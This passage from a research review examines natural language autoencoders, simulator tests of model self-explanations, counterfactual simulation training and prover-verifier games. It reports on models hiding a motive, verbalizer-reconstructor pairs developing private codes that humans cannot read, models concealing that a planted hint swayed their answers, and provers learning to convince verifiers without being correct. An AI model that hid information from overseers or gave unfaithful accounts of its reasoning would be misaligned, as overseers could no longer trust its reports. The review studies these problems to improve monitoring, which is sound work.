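Other models can use the descriptions too. Lek and colleagues gave an AI judge descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, without the original passages. The judge picked the real continuation of the passage out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Anthropic also tested whether an AI agent could find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools.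 Neither the judge nor the agent had trained with the verbalizer, so the descriptions cannot consist entirely of private code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality still declined steadily during training, which they attribute to a reward that does not depend on prose quality. Part of the decline may come from the logarithm they used in the reward to reduce the influence of a few very large errors. When they removed it in informal experiments, training was slower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE. The same reconstructor architecture can therefore lead to better or worse prose depending on how the designer scales its error.

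Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, expected to find a private dialect in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B but did not. A model that had not trained with the NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor rewrote 60 descriptions while keeping their claims. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of another activation would have. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones. The rewriting model was also related to the verbalizer, so the two may share tendencies from their original training.

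Shuffling the words of a description moved the reconstruction 15.2% as far. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any convention between the explaining model and the reconstructor concerns word order more than word choice. That seems too strong, since English depends on word order and shuffling would also damage a description that used no such convention.

### A sandbox where codes did appear

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes in a setting simple enough that every fact about the input is known. Each story fills in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, each chosen from between 8 and 20 options. A small target model reads the story, and the verbalizer receives an activation taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation cannot contain those last two facts.

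In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror, painting and finding a shell. Only the name was right, yet the reconstruction scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To find out which words were responsible, Dingeto changed one claim at a time:

grounding of a claim = score of the description − score with that claim changed

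A claim counts as grounded if replacing it lowers the score by more than a threshold, here 0.05. Replacing "mirror" with another object lowered the score by 0.11, replacing "market" by 0.10, and replacing "paint" by 0.14. Replacing "Mia", the one correct fact about the first half of the story, lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor relied much more on a mirror that was not in the story than on the correct name.

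The false words depended on a convention that only the original verbalizer and reconstructor shared, rather than on a loose relation to the truth. Dingeto tested this by giving the same descriptions to a second reconstructor that had trained separately and had never received this verbalizer's output. Where codes had appeared, the share of claims that were grounded fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True claims kept their grounding, so the new reconstructor was not just worse at the job. All five runs with the standard method developed such codes.

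Dingeto got rid of the codes without changing the listener. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes how the target itself learns. While the target trains to predict text, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts, such as the place and the object, from its activations. The target's loss becomes

prediction loss + w × the predictors' loss

where w sets how much the second part counts. This encourages the target to store the chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. New verbalizers for these targets stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs developed a code. Since the NLA training was the same as before, a co-trained listener was evidently not enough to produce a code by itself. It also mattered how clearly the activation held the facts.

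The benefit was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. The words that the verbalizer placed in the recent context were actually there 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it, so false words remained common. RECAP also requires someone to choose the facts in advance and keep the predictors in place during later training, so it cannot help with a finished model unless someone retrains it.

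### How both results can hold

The paraphrase tests and the swap to a new reconstructor detect different kinds of code. Paraphrasing can break a code that depends on wording, such as the choice between "sofa" and "couch", but not one that depends on false content. A paraphrase or French translation of the sandbox example would still place Mia at a market with a mirror. If the reconstructor has learned that mirrors go with a certain kind of activation, the code still works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured their rewritten descriptions with the reconstructor that had trained with the verbalizer, and that reconstructor would have learned any such code.

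The settings also differ in how the reconstructor relates to the target, which may matter more. In the sandbox, the target is a tiny model that learned only from the template stories, and the reconstructor comes from a separate language model. The ordinary meaning of "compass" doesn't help that reconstructor guess the target's activations until training teaches it the connection, and training could just as easily teach it to connect "mirror" with the same activations. Anthropic's reconstructor is a copy of the target, so plain words have an advantage from the start. A listener that shares the target's knowledge may therefore make honest English more rewarding, but this is only a guess, because none of these studies compares the two kinds of reconstructor on the same target.

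Both systems had a warm start, so a warm start doesn't prevent codes. Dingeto's warm start taught the verbalizer to describe the whole story, including the activity and the ending, which the activation could not contain. The verbalizer still had to write something in those places, and because those words had no true content to convey, they could encode other information. Claude's summaries had no fixed places to fill and no short list of permitted words.

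Anthropic's tests are thus good evidence against codes in phrasing but weak evidence about codes in false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, the reconstruction suffered most from losing true claims, then false claims on a related subject, then unrelated false claims. This could happen without a code, because a false claim can still indicate the right subject, as when it names the wrong king from the right dynasty. Giving the same descriptions to an independent reconstructor would help to show whether the false claims also carry a code.

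### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

Even without any private code, a description can score highly while getting many facts wrong. Dingeto applied the one-claim test to the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded (1.6% with the strictest threshold and 4.2% with the most lenient).

The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. In a control where Dingeto knew that the activation encoded a topic, the test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Descriptions also tend to repeat themselves, so changing one mention of Korea may have little effect if three others remain. Many specific facts were also hardly present in the activation. Simple decoders recovered them about a third as accurately as the gist.

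The reconstructor seems to use the gist of a description. When Dingeto blanked out the content words, the description kept 4% of its score, while a paraphrase kept 89%. The verbalizer loses almost no score by inventing a detail on the right subject.

Denamganaï describes this as a mismatch between two games. In training, the reconstructor has to recover one activation, and the score does not depend on rival descriptions. A person checking a model has to decide which of several descriptions of the same activation is true. To compare the two games, Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader and measured how close its reconstruction from each description came to the real activation.

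The verbalizer's description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent alternatives that changed a single claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, where guessing would give 50%. One alternative changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The test was generous, since the stand-in had the activation itself and complete information about the verbalizer's tendencies. It used only 35 conversations and covered only claims that anyone with the original conversation could check. Random one-word swaps scored between 48% and 51%, so the reconstructor may have been slightly sensitive to truth.

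One false word adds little to the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction only slightly, and almost exactly at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem is a fair approximation for such small angles, so the new error is √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 degrees, an increase of only 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much.

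Šekrst and Geld make a philosophical version of this point with an imagined description of an activation. The description says that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news would earn no extra reward unless its wording happened to shift the reconstruction. The same would be true of a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. A good score therefore shows that the description is sufficient for finding the activation, but not that its account of what the activation does is true.

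Intervening in the target model can provide some of the missing evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's rhymes, and about half of its attempts ended cleanly with the new rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but they attribute the evidence to the steering experiment, not the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for any other words that the reconstructor turned into the same activation.

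This supports Anthropic's advice that readers of NLA output look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. Checking works best for claims about the text, because readers can compare them with the original, but there is no such original for claims about a hidden intention.

### When more training stops helping

Two studies found no drop in false claims with longer training, although a drop would be expected if true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues, who repeated the method on three open models, found that it rose. By the end of training, between 78% and 84% of their models' claims either contradicted the passage or had no support in it. One passage gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer known as Jonn Hart. The description correctly said that the text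 was revealing a real name, but it gave three wrong ones. The two studies used different models and different AI judges, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

The descriptions in Lek and colleagues' runs also became more useful for answering questions about the passage. Training added both information and errors, so FVE is a poor guide to when to stop.

Bazzani and Mossing tracked a wider set of tests over 500 rounds of training. Scores on every test improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, some continued to improve, some levelled off, and two declined while the reconstruction reward was still rising. One of the two that declined tested whether descriptions revealed the period in which an old book was written. The other tested whether they mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formulas, when Qwen3-8B answered a mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning. Bazzani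 and Mossing suggest that such information helps the reconstructor less than other details that could fill the same space. They also note that, in an earlier test, NLAs did not help predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

Adding a second source of reward can reduce the errors, but its effect depends on when in training it is used. Bazzani and Mossing had an AI judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the verbalizer vague. For an announcement about Korean classes at Cornell, the ordinary NLA had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge wrote of a "likely university setting". Using the judge only in 50 extra rounds at the end made claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

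### Changing what the reconstructor has to do

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor's having to commit to a single guess. Imagine that an activation is an arrow that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that limits it to east or west has ruled out half the possibilities, which is worth one bit. But the average of east and west is zero, and so is the average of all four. When h and ĥ both have length 1, the lowest expected loss after reading a description z is

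2 − 2 × ‖average of the activations compatible with z‖

This comes to 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement because the statement doesn't change the average.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy arrow points north-east. The reconstructor would have to hedge between north and east, but the description rules out north, so the answer must be east. Adding up the errors over many noise levels produces a reward that approximates how probable the real activation is given the description. In this example, the statement about east and west earns about its full bit.

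| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful overall, but became slightly worse for predicting the target's response on two of the three models. Most of their claims were still wrong or unsupported. An AI judge made all these measurements, and a caveat in the paper is that some differences between the runs had nothing to do with the reward.

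Flow-NLA does not fit the simplest version of the idea that better-informed listeners lead to worse writing. Its reconstructor has part of the answer before it reads the text, yet the text contained fewer defects. But the comparison changed both the listener's task and the reward, so it cannot show the effect of the extra information alone.

### Does a stronger reconstructor make the text harder to read?

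The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small one by Dingeto, in which a reconstructor with 3 billion parameters did no better or worse than one with 0.5 billion. The target model was Pythia-160M after RECAP training. Dingeto measured the share of words named in the description that occurred in the last 64 tokens of the passage. This measures the accuracy of individual words, but not private codes or how well people could read the text. It is also unclear which model was made larger, because the main text refers to the reconstructor but the appendix refers to the "reader", a word it also uses for the model that receives the activation.

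In a separate run, Dingeto gave both the verbalizer and the reconstructor more trainable parameters and more training. The share of correct words rose from 44% to 57% with RECAP, and from 6% to 15% without it. These results don't suggest that stronger pairs write less truthfully, but they can't isolate the reconstructor's effect because the verbalizer improved too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models. The NLA for Opus 4.6, the most capable model, had the lowest FVE but did best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were. The target, the verbalizer, the reconstructor and the amount of training all differed between the NLAs, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a comparison of model sizes.

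None of these studies varied the reconstructor's strength alone and then measured how well people could read the descriptions. Such an experiment would change only the reconstructor's size or prior training and keep the target, verbalizer, warm start, KL penalty and token limit the same. It would need to test both copies of the target and other models of the same size, because a copy has an advantage that the others lack. Anthropic has released its training code, and the reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 processors, so a version with smaller models should be affordable.

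## Explaining behaviour to a simulator

A model's behaviour is easier to check than an activation, because no one has a correct description of an activation to compare an explanation with. Anyone who can run the model can change the question and see whether the answer changes. A simulator tries to predict the new answer from the original question and the model's original answer and explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, set this task for both people and models. One of their questions was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars differ from bowling pins in shape and weight, and that they are meant to honour acting, not to be knocked over. In the follow-up question, the Oscars have been modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4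 should now answer yes if the obstacle was shape and weight, but still answer no if it was purpose. The explanation gives both reasons without ranking them, so the simulator has to work out which one matters.

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how much an explanation improves predictions about altered inputs like this one:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a simulator predicts the answers to 100 follow-up questions and gets 60 right without explanations and 75 right with them. The gain is 15 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

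normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the score is 15/40, or 37.5%. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

### What the simulator already knows

A useful explanation can look worthless if the simulator is strong enough to guess well without it. Hong and Roth created one set of follow-up questions by adding a relevant fact or two to the original question. On these questions, GPT-4's explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, from 58.8% to 80.5%, but raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 only from 80.1% to 81.9%.

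Normalizing doesn't solve this problem. The weaker simulator's normalized gain is 53% and the stronger one's is 9%. The mistakes GPT-4.1 still made were probably the difficult ones, which needed information the explanations didn't contain.

A strong simulator can also fill in what an explanation leaves out. Mayne and colleagues describe a case from an earlier study, in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, but a simulator that knows they weigh about a gram can correctly predict that the model will say yes, as long as the model knows it too. The explanation then gets credit for the simulator's general knowledge. To limit this, Mayne and colleagues use follow-up cases that differ from the original in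 at most two features.

Explanations may help simulators partly by giving information about the task, which would help in predicting any competent model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with questions about short passages, using GPT-5-mini as the simulator. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain therefore came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, and a smaller part was specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped simulators more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

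In the passage experiment, the simulator's accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, when a fixed template quoted the most influential sentence of the passage. It rose by about 2 points when another model rewrote the same evidence as a fluent sentence of its own. Training a speaker on this simulator's success would therefore reward quoting the right sentence more than writing well.

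### When the explanation contains the answer

Early tests asked the simulator to predict the model's answer to the original question, but an explanation can simply state that answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that if you run too hard, you are likely to be exhausted. A simulator can predict the answer from this explanation without any insight into the model.

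Hase and colleagues call this *leakage*. To detect it, they show the simulator the explanation without the question. If the simulator still predicts the answer, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

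Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Among those 80, the simulator's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, a gain of 35 points. Among the other 20, it falls from 60% to 55%, a loss of 5 points. The ordinary gain is 27 points, because most of the explanations leak. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (35 − 5)/2, or 15 points.

Leaking doesn't make an explanation bad. By the same test, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. At 97%, only 30 explanations in every 1,000 would determine half of the score, so the score could be very noisy. The adjustment also depends on the simulator. Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, which is small by today's standards. A stronger model could infer the answer from subtler wording, so more explanations would be classed as leaking.

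In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had the simulator predict answers to new questions, which makes restating the old answer much less useful. But they measured the simulator's accuracy only when it had explanations, so they could not separate the explanation's contribution from good guessing. Later studies again compared accuracy with and without explanations.

### Training against a simulator

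Hase and colleagues had already tried training explanations to help a simulator while penalizing leakage, which improved their scores in some settings. *Counterfactual Simulation Training*, by Hase and Potts, applies the idea to the reasoning that a modern language model writes before it answers. It has five steps:

1. **Make a pair of questions.** In one version, the first question contains a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the generic version, a language model writes a related second question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
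2. **Answer both questions.** The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each. For generic pairs, it answers the first question 16 times.
3. **Run the simulator.** The simulator reads the first question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the second question. It then predicts the model's second answer. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison.
4. **Rewrite the failures.** If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it with both questions and both answers in view. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
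5. **Train the model.** Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the failed reasoning less probable. Reasoning that corrected the simulator's prediction, or spoiled it, gets extra weight. The process then repeats for up to six rounds.

In the generic version, Hase and Potts look for second questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer. A simulator that relied on its own knowledge would get these wrong, so it has to use the model's reasoning. This makes an explanation's value easier to detect when the simulator is strong, but the choice of questions then depends on the simulator, so gains measured with different simulators are not directly comparable.

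### Large gains with hints, small gains without them

For planted hints, the simulator has to detect whether the hint changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts combine two rates into one score:

score = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that never flagged a hint would score zero. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 35 points. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%.

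The trained model's admissions are easy to read. In one question, a user has eaten the doughnut that their husband was saving for breakfast, and says they don't think it was a big deal. Before training, the model noted this opinion and answered in line with it, but didn't admit that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would have answered yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Even a weak simulator could predict how the model would have answered if the user hadn't given an opinion, because that answer is in the reasoning. The rewriting instructions ask for this format, with an argument for the original answer followed by an announcement of the change.

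With generic questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not always because of better reasoning. On two of four datasets, the simulator's predictions also improved without the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the reasoning's contribution grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. Accuracy did not improve on a fifth dataset, MMLU. Hase and Potts had trouble finding MMLU questions on which the model and simulator disagreed, so the simulator's accuracy started high, which left less room for explanations to help.

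Another reason for the small gain is that the model can't foresee which follow-up question the simulator will face. Hase and Potts showed this by moving the hint from the first question to the second. The model then had to describe how a hint would affect it without knowing which hint was coming. It guessed, and might discuss a comment marking the correct answer when the second question contained a professor's opinion.

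One of their generic examples also suggests that a simulator can use muddled reasoning. The first question asks the model whether it makes sense that a parent has stopped taking a child camping because the child can swim. The second changes the reason to the child's being unable to swim. The model rejects both reasons. After training, its reasoning on the first question included the claim that "lacking that skill would not be a prerequisite for attending". Read literally, this means that campers don't have to be unable to swim. The simulator apparently took it to mean that campers don't have to be able to swim, and predicted the second answer correctly. A person might have paused at that sentence, but it counts as a success under the reward.

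Training largely failed for hints against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these hints rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. The model fitted its training examples perfectly in both cases, so the problem was generalising to new questions. A rise in simulatability on one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to report its reasons in general.

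### The same reward, but different lengths

Hase and Potts also compared rewriting with pure reinforcement learning, in which the model had to find successful reasoning by itself. Rewriting scored 78% after two hours, a level that reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach. On hints not seen in training, rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept it nearly the same, at 133.

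The length of a model's reasoning is a poor sign of how much detail a listener needs. Reinforcement learning and rewriting used the same reward, so the simulator did not require the model to write more. Longer reasoning was probably somewhat more likely to mention the hint, and reinforcement learning then made all long reasoning more common. Rewriting could add the admission directly without changing the rest.

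The simulator's ability to reason mattered for reinforcement learning. Hase and Potts usually have the simulator answer immediately, and with most such simulators reinforcement learning worked very poorly. It worked best when the simulator could write out its reasoning first. This may be because a simulator that reasons can draw useful inferences from a partial admission, so the model gets some reward before it has learned to make a full one. With rewriting, whether the simulator reasoned first made almost no difference by the end. However, these comparisons varied the simulator only between runs, and Hase and Potts report no test of a trained model on a simulator that wasn't used in its training. The doughnut example is reassuring, but the scores alone can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to another reader.

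### Explanations that helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones

Planted hints are an artificial test because the researcher already knows what might have influenced the model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects 30 responses to each prompt and has an AI agent pick out an odd behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

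In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range of possible values in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. The original names seem to have suggested a range that the code did not produce.

The simulator judges claims drawn from these experiments, each stating that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible, since the agent had considered each one worth testing.

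Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour by imitating the agent's reports. Five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the very capable Claude Opus 4.8, judged claims with and without the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the simulators. Explanations from both trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

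The paper's account of the harm is that the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Another of its experiments supports the part about being wrong. Karvonen and colleagues asked the trained models why they had given an answer that agreed with a planted hint:

| Trained model and hint | Blamed the hint when it had changed the answer | Blamed the hint when it had not |
|---|---|---|
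| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 70% | 29% |

The smaller model's explanations were almost useless for telling whether the hint had mattered, even though the model could learn the difference. Another copy, trained to predict, yes or no, whether removing the user's opinion would change its answer, predicted yes in 82% of the cases where it would and 9% of those where it would not.

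It is less certain whether the strong simulators lost accuracy because they believed such mistakes. The larger model's explanations were more discriminating, yet they also hurt strong simulators. The paper does not directly test whether the losses came from the incorrect explanations.

The same explanations could help a weak simulator and hurt a strong one. Suppose they point to the right prediction 65% of the time, and every simulator follows them. A simulator that would have scored 55% by itself gains 10 points, and one that would have scored 80% loses 15. Both understood the text equally well, so a weak simulator's gain doesn't show that an explanation is clearer or more truthful. Surprisingly, the strong simulators did not learn to distrust the explanations, though nothing in the test told them which predictions had been wrong.

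In this experiment, a reward based on the weakest simulators would have favoured explanations that misled the strongest ones, which shows a danger in training an explaining model with a weak simulator. The result doesn't show what a model trained that way would write, because the models here learned by imitation and not from a simulator's reward.

### Adding tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues also gave strong simulators access to three tools that read the explained model's activations. Besides natural language autoencoders, they tested activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many separate features with short labels. The table gives the probability that a simulator rated a true claim about Gemma-3-27B above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing:

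| Tool | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any simulator's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions often included both the feature that an edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but they presented one as the cause of the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. This fits the earlier finding that the descriptions identify the subject of an activation better than they explain it.

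Some of the descriptions were misleading in the way that Karvonen and colleagues suspect the trained explanations are. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user had not named, and it chose "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the simulator concluded that Gemma had chosen the name for its fame and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, the simulator had leaned towards the right answer.

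All three simulators in the table were strong models that could already learn a lot from the transcript. A weaker simulator might have gained something from these tools, as one did from the trained explanations, but the study did not test this.

### Why Mayne and colleagues found larger benefits

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models with five simulators. Every model's explanations improved the simulators' accuracy on average, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the simulators' mistakes.

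The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between Mayne and colleagues' results and those of Karvonen and colleagues, who suggest this themselves. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions ask for a yes-or-no judgement about a person described by a short list of facts, such as whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease. A follow-up case changes one or two of those facts, so an explanation that names the most important ones will often cover the change. In an open-ended conversation, almost any word might be responsible for the behaviour, and the model has to identify which one.

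Their simulators were also mid-range, from gpt-oss-20b to Gemini 3 Flash, and the headline figures are averages over all five. These averages could hide a benefit to some simulators and harm to others. But Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different combinations of simulators, so the benefit does not seem to depend on any single one.

Even in this favourable setting, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five simulators into making the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that its principle was not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve. A stronger simulator would not necessarily have predicted this, because the false explanation was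 clear and reasonable.

### People as simulators

A model is a cheap substitute for a human simulator, but the substitution can greatly exaggerate the benefit of an explanation. Hong and Roth gave GPT-4's explanations to 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, as well as to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, but the people always had to choose yes or no. Averaging the results over the different kinds of follow-up question gives:

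| Simulator | Questions attempted, without → with explanations | Correct when it guessed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% → 84% | 84% → 86% | 44% → 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% → 82% | 84% → 87% | 55% → 72% |
| People | 100% → 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |

The models' large gains came mostly from attempting more questions, as their accuracy on the questions they attempted rose by only 2 or 3 points. The explanations helped them attempt more questions without becoming less accurate, but the scoring rule magnifies the effect. If the models had tossed a coin whenever they declined, their overall gains would have been about 15 and 9 points instead of 30 and 17. The weaker model's advantage would also have shrunk, because it had declined more often at the start.

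The people's gain of 2 points is small enough that it may be due to chance, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone away from a correct prediction. People did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question.

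The volunteers did worst on questions like the one about the modified Oscars, which remove the reason for the original answer. They got 36% of these right without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than chance. The study's instructions had suggested that a model might give the opposite answer when a question reverses a condition, and the volunteers may have relied too much on this suggestion.

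The two models were also poor predictors of what the volunteers would say. GPT-3.5-turbo made the same prediction as the volunteers about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57%, and explanations did not increase either model's agreement with them. So a designer can't assume that either the weaker or the stronger of two models is more like a human reader.

### Choosing a simulator

The choice of simulator should start from the person who will read the explanations. If that reader will have the original question and some knowledge of the subject, the simulator should have them too. If the reader will be a novice but the simulator can fill in missing facts, the speaker will get credit for explanations the novice cannot use. A small trial with real readers is worth the expense, because neither simulator in Hong and Roth's study was a reliable substitute for them.

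The best simulator for training may not be the best one for testing. Hase and Potts's results suggest that reinforcement learning benefits from a simulator that can reason its way from a partial explanation to the right prediction. But training with such a simulator could also reward explanations that are too vague or muddled for anyone else to follow. A designer could train with a capable simulator and test with weaker ones, including at least one not used in training.

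Each simulator should answer the same questions under the same rule about declining to guess. Researchers should report its accuracy with and without explanations, as well as how many predictions the explanations corrected and how many they spoiled. If only strong simulators benefit, the explanations may depend on knowledge or inference that weaker ones lack. If weak simulators benefit while strong ones lose accuracy, the most likely problem is false information, which simplifying the text would not fix. An average over all the simulators could show no effect in either case.

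## Choosing the size of a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of their verifier far more widely than anyone has varied a reconstructor or simulator. They trained a model to write solutions for verifiers whose training compute ranged from one ten-thousandth of the model's own to an equal amount. Training worked in the middle of that range but broke down at both ends. They ran a reliable test with human readers at only one verifier size, so the comparison is better evidence about training than about what people can follow.

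### A game against an untrusted prover

A speaker rewarded whenever a verifier accepts its solution can learn to be convincing without being right. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a game for this situation. The speaker, called the *prover*, earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes" to a question, whatever the true answer is. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, so it should learn to rely only on what it can check for itself.

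The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover that nobody trusts has to convince a verifier with limited computing power. Such a system can work because checking is often easier than solving. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may be impractical, but multiplying two proposed factors is quick. A proof system needs two properties:

- *Completeness*: when the true answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier.
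- *Soundness*: when the true answer is "no", no prover can convince the verifier.

Whether the game leads to such a system depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that it does if the verifier commits before it receives the problem and the prover then responds. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information to answer "no" when "no" is correct. If the verifier already has the problem when it commits, it can choose the right answer and ignore the prover.

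In one experiment, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign in one of the two colours. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, so it needed the prover to show it where the plus sign was. After training, the prover sent the sign's location when the sign was the right colour. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

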